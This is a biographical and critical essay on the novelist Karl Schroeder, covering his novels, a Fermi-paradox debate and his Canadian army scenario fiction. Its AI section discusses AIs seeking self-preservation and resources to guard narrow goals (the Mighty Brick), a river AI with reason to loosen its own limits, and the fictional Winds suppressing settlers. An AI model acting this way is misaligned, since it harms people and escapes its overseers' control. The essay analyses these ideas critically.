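# Karl Schroeder: Science-Fiction Novelist and Foresight Consultant

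## Life and publishing career

Karl Schroeder (born 4 September 1962) is a Canadian science-fiction novelist who also works as a consultant in strategic foresight, the practice of working out several possible futures so that an organisation can make better decisions now. He published eleven solo novels between 2000 and 2019, most of them with the New York publisher Tor.

"Foresight and plotting science fiction are very different things," Schroeder told Kirkus Reviews in an interview about his novel *Lockstep*. Foresight serves decisions in the present, he said, while in fiction he goes where his imagination takes him. In practice, the two overlap. He conceded in the same interview that foresight had shaped the daily life of his invented society, and the Canadian army has twice hired him to turn a military study into a story. In Lightspeed's interview *Karl Schroeder* (2014), he said that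 telling a story brings out hidden assumptions, because the writer finds that some part of the plan would not work. If that is right, his novels and consulting are partly the same activity, and it makes sense to consider them together.

### From Brandon to *The Claus Effect*

Schroeder grew up in Brandon, Manitoba, in a Mennonite family whose community had settled the south of the province in the 1870s. Interviewed by Perlmutter and Giesbrecht for *Mennonite in the Solar System* (2006), he traced his reading to his mother's bookshelf, which held four feet of murder mysteries above four feet of science fiction. His brothers and sister mostly read the mysteries, while he read the science fiction, chiefly Andre Norton's young-adult novels. The pulp writer A. E. van Vogt came from the same small community, but Schroeder denied being influenced by him and named Samuel Delany, Michael Ondaatje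 and Joseph Conrad as models. He said he kept the Mennonite conviction that people must make moral decisions themselves and not leave them to distant authorities.

Schroeder lived in Edmonton, Winnipeg and Vancouver before moving to Toronto in 1986 to pursue writing, according to the first-person biography in Worlds Without End's *Karl Schroeder*. A story later titled "The Cold Convergence" won the Context fiction contest in 1989, and his "The Pools of Air" appeared the next year in *Tesseracts3*, part of a series of Canadian anthologies.

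Schroeder gained wider notice with "The Toy Mill", a collaboration with the Toronto writer David Nickle. The two describe how they wrote it in *Merry Christmas you ungrateful bastards!*, an essay on Schroeder's website. They drafted the story at one of their workshop's weekend retreats, on a farm owned by the University of Toronto, taking turns at one portable typewriter and sometimes swapping after a single sentence. They wrote about 10,000 words that weekend and kept 3,000. In the story, a girl named Emily wishes to be one of Santa Claus's elves, and Claus, a brute who runs the North Pole as a Victorian factory, grants the wish. The story won the 1993 Aurora Award, the Canadian science-fiction prize, for best short work in English. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Aurora Awards 1993* shows that Schroeder's solo story "Hopscotch" was nominated for the same award.

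Schroeder and Nickle extended the story into *The Claus Effect*, which Tesseract Books published in autumn 1997. Its Santa hates humanity and discovers that the best revenge is to give children exactly what they ask for. Later in the book, Emily is an adult working in security for a big-box store, and Claus has begun answering the American government's Christmas wishes for weapons. The book satirizes a consumer society in which nobody asks whether a wish is worth granting. John Clute, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Schroeder, Karl*, calls the satire "surprisingly savage".

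Sources disagree about whether this was Schroeder's first novel. The biographical entry *Schroeder, Karl 1962-* counts it as his first. Clute lists it as a collection, presumably because its opening section is the earlier short story, and Schroeder's own website lists *Ventus* (2000) as his first novel. The reviewer Christian Sauvé avoids the problem in *Permanence, Karl Schroeder* (2003) by calling *Permanence* the "second solo novel", since *Ventus* was the first novel Schroeder wrote alone.

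During the same years, Schroeder helped run the writers' association SF Canada, which dates its founding to 1989 and its incorporation under its present name to 1992. He was a founding member, vice president in 1994–95 and president in 1996–97, according to *Schroeder, Karl 1962-*; 49th Shelf's *Karl Schroeder* gives the same dates for his presidency. In 2000 he and the novelist Cory Doctorow published *The Complete Idiot's Guide to Publishing Science Fiction*, a handbook on the genre, its conventions and the business of getting into print.

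### The novels, 2000 to 2019

In December 2000, Tor published *Ventus*, a novel about a planet whose machine caretakers fail to recognise the human settlers they were built to serve. The *New York Times* named it a notable book for 2001, and it reached the shortlist of the Sunburst Award, one of Canada's two main prizes for fantastic fiction.

*Permanence* followed in 2002. Schroeder's *Biographical information* lists it under June, though Doctorow announced it at Boing Boing (2002) on 1 May. Its heroine, Rue Cassels, flees an abusive brother and claims a derelict starship. She comes from the halo worlds, settlements around brown dwarfs (objects too big to be planets and too small to be stars) that were once linked by slow ships called cyclers. A faster-than-light drive that works only near bright stars has ruined that trade, and the bright worlds belong to an empire where owners collect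 royalties on nearly everything, including manufactured objects and genes. The novel won the 2003 Aurora for best long work in English.

*Lady of Mazes* (July 2005) returns to the future setting of *Ventus* and depicts a society living inside layers of virtual reality. The story collection *The Engine of Recall* also came out in 2005, although *Schroeder, Karl 1962-* dates it to 2006.

Schroeder then spent most of a decade on the Virga series, set inside a balloon 5,000 miles across that floats in deep space and has air but almost no gravity. A central sun heats it and dozens of smaller ones light it. The inhabitants fight naval wars and sword duels in mid-air with roughly steampunk equipment. The five books are *Sun of Suns* (October 2006), *Queen of Candesce* (August 2007), *Pirate Sun* (August 2008), *The Sunless Countries* (August 2009) and *Ashes of Candesce* (February 2012). The first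 was nominated for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award and is the most widely translated. Clute thinks the series is less ambitious in its cosmology than the *Ventus* books, but engaging in the detail of its setting.

*Analog* serialised *Lockstep* from December 2013, and Tor published it as a book in 2014. The novel returns to the problem in *Permanence* of how to maintain a civilisation of many worlds when ships are slow. In *Lockstep*, everybody hibernates on the same schedule, thirty years asleep and one month awake, so travellers who spend decades in transit seem to arrive overnight. Forty years of waking life on that schedule take more than 14,000 years of real time, so the seventeen-year-old Toby McGonigal can sleep for millennia and wake to find his younger siblings still alive, ruling an empire and trying to kill him. Schroeder conceded to *Lightspeed* that a planet running in real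 time would produce 360 times as much as a sleeping one, but replied that it would also use up its resources 360 times as fast and that its people could trade with far fewer worlds in a lifetime. *Lockstep* won the 2015 Aurora Award for young-adult fiction.

*The Million* (2018) follows those who stay awake under a similar arrangement. A million rich people have the Earth to themselves, except when huge numbers of interstellar visitors arrive. Clute gives the interval between visits as a decade, but Worlds Without End lists the book in the *Lockstep* series, whose main timetable would make it thirty years. *Stealing Worlds*, a near-future novel about virtual reality and climate change, came out in June 2019.

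Critics tend to both praise and fault Schroeder's books for how much they contain. Sauvé, who says he can do without a story if the ideas are good enough, put Schroeder on his list of authors to buy in hardcover. *Publishers Weekly* complained that parts of *Permanence* read like digressions from an anthropology study. Schroeder quotes the remark on his own page about the novel, where he cheerfully admits to having put in everything but the kitchen sink. A *Kirkus* reviewer found the ideas in *Lady of Mazes* often hard to follow. Clute is favourable on the whole in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. He calls *Permanence* "exuberantly complicated", finds the satire in *Lockstep* sometimes very sharp, and thinks Schroeder, after twenty years of challenging preconceptions, is likely to keep stretching the genre.

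### Intelligence as a passing phase

Astronomers later took up one idea in *Permanence*. It answers a question that Enrico Fermi put to colleagues over lunch in 1950: if the Galaxy contains other civilisations, where are they? Even slow ships could spread across the Galaxy in about ten million years. Earth-like planets are on average 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than the Earth, so some civilisation should have had ample time to reach us, or at least to build something visible from here.

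The astrobiologists in the novel have starships and several centuries of fieldwork, and they have found plenty of remains but no species like their own. They reason that intelligence is like any other trait, which a species keeps only while it is useful. Consciousness helps an animal deal with the unforeseen. Once the animal has mastered something, it stops thinking about it, just as people walk without thinking and throw a stone without calculating its path. One character argues that, given enough time, physics and engineering could become just as automatic, and a species could maintain its machines without needing to think.

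A second idea is that an animal whose body suits its surroundings outlasts one that depends on a working society. Humans could move into a crocodile swamp with pumps and breathing gear, but over a million years there would be wars, breakdowns and mad bombers. Each time the equipment failed, the crocodiles would take the swamp back, because they only need to swim and eat. In the novel, a civilisation called Dis, about three billion years old, knew of this danger and tried to escape it, but on world after world its people gave way to better-adapted descendants with no tools, culture or records.

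Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, reconstructed the argument in an essay also titled *Permanence* (2004), which the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* printed the following year. He called the position adaptationist, after the view in evolutionary biology that natural selection accounts for most traits of most organisms. On his reading, a species first adapts directly to its home planet, then goes through a short and unstable period of adapting through technology, and finally returns to direct adaptation on many scattered worlds. He also inferred that a fast-evolving species would lose its intelligence sooner, whereas astronomers usually suppose that it would become a galactic power sooner.

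Of the two strands, only the one about crocodiles explains why the sky is quiet. A species that built starships by instinct, as beavers build dams, would be as conspicuous as one that built them on purpose, so the technology has to disappear too.

Ćirković already had doubts in 2004. With the biologists Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, he raised six difficulties in *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (2005). Given the last point, the most damaging concerns ruins. On Schroeder's account, a technological age may still last millions of years, long enough to enclose a star in energy collectors, and such a structure would long outlive its builders. Searches of the Sun's neighbourhood have found none. A defender can answer that the neighbourhood is a small part of the Galaxy, and that the novel's explorers find their relics by travelling to them. But the argument then works only if most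 civilisations leave little behind, and it includes no reason to expect that.

Their objection from culture is nearly as strong. Technological species plan, and they may replace themselves with machines, so natural selection may not continue to govern them. Such species could also build layers of safeguards, each a backup for the one before, and keep adding more. Dis tried this and failed, but Schroeder invented that failure, so it isn't evidence that real safeguards would fail. However, machines that copied themselves imperfectly would also compete and drift, so becoming machines might only postpone the problem.

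Ćirković and his co-authors also question whether a species could ever master everything. If there is always more to learn, a species will keep meeting the unforeseen, and consciousness will remain useful. They allow that an adaptationist could reply that *useful* knowledge is finite, but they put the burden of proof on whoever makes that claim. Another difficulty is that surviving a mass extinction depends more on luck than on fitness. Gamma-ray bursts, which are enormous stellar explosions, may have repeatedly sterilised much of the Galaxy until recently. In that case, no species has had a long head start, and the Galaxy's silence can be explained without a theory that species lose conscious thought.

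Their attempt to put the matter into numbers is less convincing. It comes down to a condition on three lengths of time:

*t*(life) + *t*(rise) + *t*(decline) ≥ 3.7 billion years

These are the times that life takes to produce toolmakers, that toolmakers take to reach their technological height, and that they take to revert. The authors think the condition may be hard to meet, but they estimate the first term at about 3.8 billion years for the Earth, which alone satisfies it. The condition also seems to be the wrong test, because a species that evolved quickly and vanished long ago would fail the inequality but still leave the silence Schroeder predicts.

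The sixth difficulty applies to biologists who hold that intelligence is a rare accident of evolution but also want to use adaptationism to explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations. It has little to do with Schroeder, who assumes that intelligence arises often.

Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six is decisive, but they judge the solution "ultimately quite unlikely" and think adaptation is at most part of the explanation. That seems fair, though their case rests mainly on the missing ruins and the possibility of planning. Ćirković still listed the novel among the references of a later survey, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009).

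Schroeder, who has described himself on his website as functionally innumerate, was delighted that scientists were analyzing his ideas in print. He and Ćirković became friends, and the 2005 paper thanks him for helpful discussions. He rejected the charge of nihilism. Ćirković had written that it was hard not to be revolted by the suggestion, but warned that revulsion is no argument against it. Schroeder replied that he finds it liberating to treat consciousness as one more feature of the natural world, because it "places us with the things of the world, not against them."

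In 2014, Schroeder argued against faster-than-light travel, telling Kirkus Reviews that if it were possible, there would be aliens on Earth. This argument does not assume the theory that starfaring species lose their technology. If that theory is true, the absence of visitors is much weaker evidence against faster-than-light travel.

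## Machine minds in Ventus and Stealing Worlds

Schroeder's fiction about artificial intelligence, starting with *Ventus* (2000), mostly gives minds to natural things, unlike *Permanence*, in which minds sink back into nature.

### The Winds and thalience

The designers of the planet Ventus seed it with nanotechnology to make it habitable before any people arrive. Schroeder explained on his website around 2012 that the machines in a tree would work out that they were a tree, and those in a rock that they were a rock. Each object could then tell the settlers what it was good for, so a piece of flint would offer to start a fire and a sprig of mint would announce that it was edible. This required the system to invent its own categories, and it did that too well. When the settlers landed, it classified them by its own categories instead of the ones they had counted on, and as far as they could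 tell, it didn't recognise them. The machines, which later generations called the Winds, destroyed the settlers' technology, reduced them to Stone Age conditions and fitted them into the planet's artificial ecosystems.

The novelist Jo Walton notes in Reactor's *The interesting question of thalience* (2009) that the Winds have treated every later landing the same way. Jordan Mason, who grows up on Ventus, therefore lives in what feels like a fantasy kingdom, and he can hear the waves on a lake calling out their names. Walton observes that what humans see as the Winds' rebellion is, to the Winds, becoming capable of having a point of view.

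Schroeder uses the word "thalience" for an artificial mind forming its own categories for the world instead of repeating its makers'. In a manifesto inside the novel, the aim is for nature to speak for itself, "without that voice being ours in disguise". The worry is that a computer that seems wise may only be repeating what people put into it. *Thalience*, a page by FoAM, an arts group that took up the idea, quotes Schroeder on how one might get past this. The first step would be a robot that stacks blocks, knocks them over and builds a model of the world from the results. Its successors would be cleverer and able to reproduce, and they would be put on the Moon to share their findings and refine their models.

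In an interview with Gautham Shenoy for FactorDaily around 2017, Schroeder defended the idea with the example of a self-flying aircraft. The aircraft's computer contains a theory of aerodynamics and uses it to take off, fly and land with nobody around. He argued that the aircraft would not fly if the theory were merely a human construct, and he took this as proof that objective knowledge is possible. He then supposed that machines might develop physical theories that don't include particles, flow or energy but predict events as well as ours do. People could choose between such theories on aesthetic or spiritual grounds. He thinks physics already offers such a choice, because quantum mechanics and relativity both work but contradict each other, and he suggested that perhaps we should ask which one is our favourite.

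These two claims are in tension. If very different theories can predict equally well, a safe landing shows only that the aircraft's predictions are right, not that the world really divides into the things its theory mentions. Schroeder could accept that and call only the predictions objective, but thalience would then give us more descriptions of nature, none of which would be nature's own. His example from physics is also weak, since the two theories mostly cover different phenomena, and physicists are looking for a single theory to replace them where both should apply. Classical mechanics would have been a better example, because it can be written in terms of forces or a quantity called action and makes the same predictions either way.

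Shenoy objected that letting people choose among the theories reintroduces human bias. Schroeder agreed that thalience returns to humanity in the end, but said that by then the insights are no longer merely human.

In *Lady of Mazes* (2005), people live in shared realities called manifolds. The AIs that sustain these manifolds respond to what people value, which they infer from behavior rather than spoken instructions. One manifold was built around music. Everyone in it has died, but water dripping from a rain barrel still beats a single drum, which is enough to keep the manifold going. Others want to take over its resources, but the heroine, Livia Kodaly, sneaks in at night and replaces the failing drum. Schroeder means the scene as a tribute to a reality that doesn't depend on any observer. It also shows a machine serving a value after everyone who held it is gone, which is touching when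 the value is music but might not be if the value were different.

### The Mighty Brick

Shenoy also asked how Schroeder could be so hopeful about thalience when the Winds suppress a whole human population. Schroeder told FactorDaily that the fear of rampaging AI reflects an immature view of intelligence. He said that no mind is a brain in a box that moves the world around like chess pieces, because thinking is part of acting through a body and its surroundings. This view is close to what philosophers call enactivism. He added that intelligence is always *about* something, and that only the thing it is about can be an ally or a threat.

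Schroeder uses the term "actants" for thalient systems that act in the world. His example comes from *Ashes of Candesce* (2012), in which an AI believes that it is one particular brick lying on a floor. The AI, which calls itself the Mighty Brick, fiercely protects the brick and advances its ambitions, but a brick's only ambition is to be a brick. Schroeder says that even an AI with godlike intelligence will act like a brick if it thinks it is one.

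The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have given a general reason to doubt this. Agents with very different final goals will often find the same intermediate steps useful. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays in operation, keeps that goal unchanged and gathers resources. Bostrom calls these steps instrumental goals.

Preserving a brick is a modest goal, but demolition, fire or frost could break it. A dim guard would turn away anyone carrying a hammer, while a superhuman one would foresee the demolition order and the war or property boom that might lead to one. If it cared only about the brick's survival, it would always find it worthwhile to raise the chance of survival from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, however much that harmed anyone else. People account for much of the remaining risk. A modest goal therefore doesn't limit what the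 guard would do to achieve it, and greater intelligence makes the problem worse.

Schroeder's account of the Mighty Brick describes two different machines. An AI that acted like a brick would let somebody smash it, whereas one that fiercely protects the brick does something no brick does. Schroeder could answer that the Mighty Brick has almost no means of acting, or that it takes reasonable care and then stops. Either would make it safe, but mainly because of limits on its power or effort rather than its belief about what it is. His *YouTube talk on Deodands* makes the second answer harder to give. He describes his later AIs there as rational actors in the classic economic sense, which try to maximise their own advantage, though he adds that this picture of rationality is now discredited.

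The Winds partly illustrate the objection. They bear the settlers no malice but destroy technology that competes with the system they look after, which is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of a powerful caretaker with a narrow job. But the trouble begins with the Winds' failure to see the settlers as the people they should be serving, and their guarding of the system turns that mistake into a catastrophe. An AI could make the same mistake without seeking power, or might seek power while understanding people perfectly well.

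Schroeder says he never really meant *Ventus* as a cautionary tale about runaway technology, and wanted to write about how objects see other objects. But the Winds are a problem for his argument about the brick. They think of themselves as lakes, trees and hills, just as the Mighty Brick thinks of itself as a brick, and the people around them end up in the Stone Age.

### Deodands

Schroeder used the idea in an Earth setting in "Deodand" (2010), a story for the second *METAtropolis* audio anthology. In old English law, a deodand was an object held liable for a death, such as an ox-cart that had fallen on somebody. Schroeder uses the word for an AI that takes itself to be a natural system, such as a river, a forest or a pod of whales, and acts in that system's interest.

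Around 2014 he put the proposal to blockchain developers. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed, and some developers hoped to run whole companies on one, with code in place of managers. Schroeder asked why, if a corporation can be a person, a watershed or a coral reef shouldn't have its own company, with a charter listing the services it provides.

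Deodands then appeared in the novel *Stealing Worlds* (2019) and in "The Suicide of Our Troubles", a story that *Slate* published in 2020. In a post of the same name, Schroeder says that the story is set in the same city and at the same time as the novel, and that he has been writing about the personhood of natural systems for twenty years.

By 2022 Schroeder was describing deodands as something to build. OODA Loop's *Matt Devost and Karl Schroeder Discuss The Future of Exponential Innovation* (2023) transcribes his conversation at OODAcon, a technology and security conference, where he used the example of the Magpie River in Quebec. Such a river first needs legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and to sue or be sued. The Magpie acquired a version of it in 2021, when the local Innu council and the regional municipality passed matching resolutions that gave it nine rights, including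 the right to sue. It is hard to say how much weight a court would give these resolutions, since they are local and not a provincial statute.

The river would next need sensors, so that people could monitor its condition and estimate what it needs to thrive. On the Magpie, that might mean gauges for flow, temperature and chemistry, along with fish counts. An AI would then treat the readings as the state of its own body, so a fall in oxygen would register as an injury. Legal personhood would let it respond. It might charge rafting companies a fee and spend the money on replanting the banks. It might also agree with a power company on how much water a dam must let through, and sue if the company broke the contract.

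Rivers that already have legal personhood rely on human spokesmen. New Zealand's Parliament gave the Whanganui River a legal personality in 2017 and appointed two custodians for it, one from the government and one from the Māori side, according to *unexpected things that are people*. Other people can question and replace these custodians. An AI could read far more data than they can, but somebody would still have to own it, choose its sensors and correct its mistakes. *I Am the Text. The Text is Me* disputes that New Zealand made a river a person at all, at least in the usual Western sense of a river. The legal person is Te Awa Tupua, which the act defines as a living whole with both physical and metaphysical elements, and gauges cannot measure the metaphysical ones.

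The legal side of the proposal is nevertheless gaining support. In February 2026 the Māori politician Teanau Tuiono introduced a bill in New Zealand to recognise whales as legal persons, and soon afterwards a coalition of Indigenous tribes granted personhood to the Colorado River. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) reports both moves and argues that nothing good comes of extending personhood to corporations and chatbots. A deodand that ran as a company would be a corporation, an AI and a river at once. One answer in the blockchain discussion was that investors would protect such an entity because they have a stake in it, but investors in a forest may profit most by cutting it down.

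Schroeder saw that a deodand can't simply maximise. If an AI pursued the happiness of every individual wolf in a forest, the wolves would kill all the deer and then starve. He worked on this problem with the novelist Mary Robinette Kowal for a later *METAtropolis* anthology. He drew his answer from ecology and cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Each system is free to act as long as it doesn't damage the larger system that contains it. A population of mice may do as it likes until it threatens the forest floor, and the same rule applies to the forest floor within the forest and the forest within the watershed. People would have to measure where each level begins to damage the one above it, and set the limits there.

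This answers the instrumental-goals objection better than the brick does, because it restricts what an agent may do instead of relying on the agent to want little. It also drops the idea of a rational actor that maximises its own advantage. A clever enough river would have reason to loosen its own limits, so something outside it would have to enforce them.

Somebody must also decide where a forest ends and what counts as a healthy watershed. Schroeder concedes that such decisions can never be entirely free of politics, and says he made the same point in *Ventus*. The concession weakens his case more than he admits. If its makers tell an AI that it is the Magpie River, and where the river stops, it is working with their categories, and its voice is at least partly theirs. The Winds in *Ventus* were fully thalient, but nobody could talk to them.

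*Stealing Worlds* contains millions of deodands, and Schroeder told OODA Loop's audience that their interests align pretty closely with ours. He didn't argue for this. The claim has some truth over the long run, since people need clean water and a stable climate. But rivers flood towns on their flood plains, and a thriving marsh may breed mosquitoes. Paul Weimer (2019), in *The Deeper You Go, the Bigger the Worlds Get*, was charmed that the deodands take on even the negative aspects of their landscapes. He also says that the heroine has to bargain with them, which suggests that their interests differ from hers.

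### The game economy

That heroine, Sura Neelin, is on the run in a near future where automation has taken many jobs and sensors watch nearly everything. Somebody has murdered her father, an activist doing research in Peru, and the killers are using her debts as a pretext to hunt her. She hides among people who play live-action role-playing games in the streets, wearing glasses that lay an invented world over the real one. The games have their own economy. In *Karl Schroeder's "Stealing Worlds"* (Boing Boing, 2019), Cory Doctorow describes players who trade favours and complete quests that move real goods around, alongside automated companies that make money by betting against polluters.

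For this to work, the game must tie its imaginary objects to real ones. The New York Journal of Books review of *Stealing Worlds* cites the novel's example of a crumpled Coke can. Somebody scans the can, and the system assigns it a digital key that nobody can copy. In the game, the can may look like a wallet or a pinwheel. If a player puts cryptocurrency into the wallet, the real can becomes valuable because the money is accessible only through it.

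Schroeder explained the economic side to OODA Loop's audience with a courier system from the novel. You tell a phone app that you are going downtown, and it directs you to an opaque white briefcase locked to a bike rack. If you tap to show interest in the job, an electric current turns the plastic transparent so you can see what you would be carrying. If you accept, you get an address and the bike lock opens. The briefcase unlocks for the recipient, and you earn points. In the game, you may be a count carrying a diplomatic pouch, and the delivery raises your prestige. You have done a courier's work without being paid in money. Schroeder said that this, multiplied by a million, is a new kind of economy.

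Matt Devost, who was interviewing him, immediately thought of a crowd of players unwittingly bringing together the parts of a bomb. Schroeder acknowledged the point without answering it. The transparent briefcase offers some protection because a courier can refuse a suspicious package, but the courier can't see what a hundred innocent-looking packages are for. Schroeder said that games can supply incentives where trust has broken down, but that trust is always better where people can get it.

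The blockchain also depends on trust. The ledger can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true when it was made. Developers call this the oracle problem, after the "oracles" that report outside facts to a blockchain. The key to the Coke can is secure, but somebody still has to establish that the can exists and hasn't been crushed. The problem is worse for a deodand, because anyone who tampers with the Magpie's sensors changes what its AI takes to be the state of its own body.

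Schroeder discussed this with Tristan Markwell, who writes a newsletter. Schroeder's answer is to have many digital descriptions of the world that communicate with one another, with no single official one. That would help expose a false reading when the descriptions are based on separate evidence, but it wouldn't settle which description to believe when a contract or a lawsuit depended on the difference.

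Non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, are unique blockchain entries that stand for particular things, much like the key to the Coke can. Schroeder told Markwell with some dismay that he had written a book about their good uses just before speculators discredited them by selling pictures for absurd sums. The two also discussed other technologies that might do the same job. The tokens might still work as they do in the novel, but the speculation suggests that a system for sharing resources can easily turn into one for trading assets. FoAM has come to a similar view of the technologies around thalience, which it says have in practice further concentrated capital and control.

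In the novel, the world's economy collapses and only the game economy survives, providing healthcare for all and reversing climate change. Schroeder chose this outcome, so it can't show whether such an economy would work. The reviewer for New York Journal of Books thought the ending would satisfy only readers who already accepted the economics. Publishers Weekly's review, *Stealing Worlds* (2019), was favorable but critical of some lengthy, confusing explanations. Doctorow, a friend of Schroeder's since 1986, called the novel the weirdest and most plausible vision of the future he had come across in years.

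Schroeder told OODA Loop's audience that a design company had actually built the briefcase system. He also said that he was working with a group of technologists on what he called the Deodands Project, and that working deodands were not far off. It is unclear whether the project has produced one. Markwell mentions Viv Games, through which Schroeder and others have tried to put the novel's ideas into practice. Markwell also mentions "proto-deodands" that are already starting to form, but doesn't describe a finished deodand.

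## Fiction for the army and work in strategic foresight

Schroeder had tried to put fiction to practical use before the Deodands Project. In spring 2005, the Canadian army's Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts hired him to turn the results of several foresight workshops into a story. In io9's *Karl Schroeder Talks About Futurism vs. Science Fiction*, an interview from around 2009, he recalled that the army had stacks of papers and wanted something "simple enough for a 4-star general to understand". The directorate had already invented the setting, an African city-state called Zefra, and let him do what he liked with it. He wrote 27,000 words, which the army published as a paperback.

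Schroeder calls the result scenario fiction, a story that presents a foresight study's findings to the people who commissioned it. Armies have long used fiction in a similar way, though his web page *Scenario Fictions* describes this as a new hybrid method. In an annex to the Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts' *Crisis in Zefra* (2005), Major Andrew Godefroy traces Canadian examples back to the 1880s. He also discusses a British classic, Ernest Swinton's "The Defence of Duffer's Drift", in which a lieutenant repeatedly dreams the same battle, losing until he has learned enough to win. In 1984 the Canadian army issued *First Clash*, a novel by the former tank officer Kenneth Macksey about fighting a Soviet division in West Germany. A successor came out around 1990, just as such a war was becoming unlikely, and Godefroy knows of nothing as long published between it and *Zefra*.

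### *Crisis in Zefra*

The story takes place in 2025, on the day before Zefra's first election in years. Sergeant Leslie Campbell leads a Canadian patrol of four into the old town to fill gaps in a computer model of the city. An insurgent fires a grenade at their vehicle while two young men film the fight on their phones. The insurgents' leader, Mastan Nouria, thinks that foreign games, television and websites matter more than foreign soldiers, because they will remain after the soldiers leave. He uses a game engine to fake a video of Canadians shooting into a crowd. He also fills the streets by sending each neighbourhood a different false message, such as that troops have raided a mosque, that somebody is smuggling water out of the city, or that saris are on sale. The crowds block the patrol's reinforcements, and the coalition can hardly use force on people who came out to shop.

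From Ottawa, a translator named Ebun Ishangi talks to a captured boy through a speaker in Campbell's suit. She grew up in Zefra's slums and earned her way out by playing a monster in an online game for foreign customers. The boy tells her that the attackers are heading for the water treatment plant. While the patrol fights for the plant, drones arrive carrying Nouria's last weapon, a cloud of microscopic machines that read the minerals in people's bones and kill anyone who hasn't lived in Zefra for a year or two. Nouria's deputy, Idris, moved his wife and children to the city only six months ago. He tips off the coalition, then fires his pistol at one of its aircraft so it will destroy the convoy he and Nouria are escaping in.

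The Canadians have far better equipment than the insurgents, but much of it fails. They have scattered smart dust across the city, tiny wireless sensors that watch the streets and relay messages to one another. The sensors relay software updates the same way, so the insurgents slip a worm into the update system, and the dust reports that all is quiet while gunmen run over it. Small robots use radar to search buildings for heartbeats, and the insurgents leave them balloons that pulse like hearts. Boys knock down bomb-sniffing drones with a badminton racket. Somebody lobs tennis balls over the wall of the Canadian compound to distract the laser that shoots down incoming missiles, and a real missile gets through.

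Schroeder told io9 that he hadn't planned for the phone to be so powerful. Each new weapon seemed to imply one outcome on its own, but the weapons affected one another once he put them in the same story, and the best defence against nearly all of them was a crowd summoned by phone. This is a good example of his claim that stories expose hidden assumptions. The story is weak evidence about real crowds, though, because he decided how many people would believe each message.

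The same caution applies to the tactics. At the plant, a soldier called Daz argues for sending robots to free the hostages, contrary to standard practice. He says a gunman threatens hostages to make human soldiers hesitate, but the threat is useless against a robot because it won't hesitate. Campbell agrees. The flaw is that people command the robots, and a gunman can threaten those people. The guards do this a few pages later, and the hostages survive because the robots shoot first.

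### Zefra's 2025 and the real one

Schroeder says every technology in the book was in development in 2005, and about 200 footnotes link the story to web pages on research and products of the time. The book's foresight should therefore be judged more by whether he saw which technologies would matter than by whether he imagined the right devices.

Schroeder's most accurate predictions were about information. Almost everyone in Zefra, including a street vendor selling curry, uses the internet, and most people carry a "minder", a pocket device that makes calls, shows news and records video. The first iPhone came out two years later. Schroeder also guessed well about faked war footage. Coalition analysts in the story expose the faked massacre video by pointing out that one face appears sixteen times in the crowd and that a wall matches a texture from a video game. A Canadian official doubts that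 this will help, because viewers care more about how a video makes them feel than whether it is real. In 2022 Bohemia Interactive, the studio behind the military game *Arma 3*, complained that people were passing off clips of its game as footage of the war in Ukraine.

In the story, the Canadians' camera balloon hovers fifteen kilometres over Zefra and stores 48 hours of video, which an operator can run backwards to see where a truck came from. By the early 2010s, before the story is set, the US Air Force was flying Gorgon Stare over Afghanistan, which filmed whole towns and could be used in much the same way.

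The soldiers' headsets were harder to build. In the story, they mark enemies in red, show colleagues through walls and trace a grenade back to the roof it came from. Campbell finds his uncomfortable and jokes that HMD, short for head-mounted display, stands for "Head-Mangled Display". The US Army ordered similar headsets from Microsoft in 2021, but they gave soldiers headaches and nausea in tests, and the headsets were not standard equipment in 2025.

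No army had spread smart dust over a city by 2025, and the bone-reading weapon remained imaginary. The largest omission is the cheap exploding drone, which by many accounts was causing most of the casualties in Ukraine by 2025. The insurgents in *Zefra* have converted target drones, missiles and armed robots, but they never fly a small bomb into a patrol. The story includes all the technology needed for such an attack, including palm-sized helicopters and robots that blow themselves up, but only the Canadians have it.

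### Readers and results

The army wanted the book to prompt debate more than to predict the future. The book includes a warning not to quote it as an authority on policy or tactics, and each of its four chapters ends with questions. One question is who should be able to release the locks that stop soldiers firing heavy weapons near civilians. Another is how comfortable soldiers would be taking orders entirely from a computer. The directorate set up a website for replies.

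*Zefra* found readers well beyond the army. Schroeder discussed it on CBC television in January 2007, and *Harper's* printed an excerpt that July. He had expected a tiny, specialised audience, and he found it ironic that a writer with a Mennonite background should become best known for a military project. In his own accounts of the book's success, he describes its readers and press coverage, but not any changes to what the army bought or taught. The strongest evidence that the army valued the book is that it commissioned another, though this doesn't show that the first book changed any decision.

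The critic Andrew Liptak compared *Zefra* with American military science fiction in a 2012 io9 article. According to Schroeder's post *io9 talks military SF*, Liptak praised the book for showing a peacekeeping mission with many parties and no triumphant winner. The ending supports that reading. The Canadians' operations officer, Major Monet, decides that hiding behind walls has failed, moves the troops into the streets and pays twenty dollars for a bag of curry. Ishangi wonders whether Nouria might be right that foreigners have kept the city from governing itself, and reflects that every conqueror has promised to help. Still, the good guys win, as Schroeder says, partly because an aircraft kills the man making the opposing case. Schroeder also says that the book ultimately reflects Canadian military doctrine, so the client deserves some of the credit for its restraint.

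### *Crisis in Urlia*

The second commission, for *Crisis in Urlia* (2014), came in 2010. According to the government's catalogue record, the story grew out of army work on several alternative futures, looking ahead to about 2040. Schroeder says it came out in May 2014, and the record also gives that year, but a biography at MIT Technology Review dates it to 2011 and the story's catalogue number contains the year 2013. The earlier dates may reflect when he wrote it and when the army prepared it for publication.

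Urlia is a coastal city of more than a million people in what Schroeder calls the Pakistani-Indian plurinational zone. It is less than ten years old, and its builders used new money and Chinese kits for assembling whole cities. Drought and famine have brought in a Canadian rapid-response team, and a new disease breaks out while the team is there. *Zefra* mostly follows a squad, whereas *Urlia* is about command and control, or how to direct an operation involving so many organisations. In his announcement *Crisis in Urlia published*, Schroeder also promises online nations and religions, food produced without farming, 3D-printed buildings and a crowdsourced military that "some might find downright shocking". He thought the two army books were probably his most rigorous science fiction.

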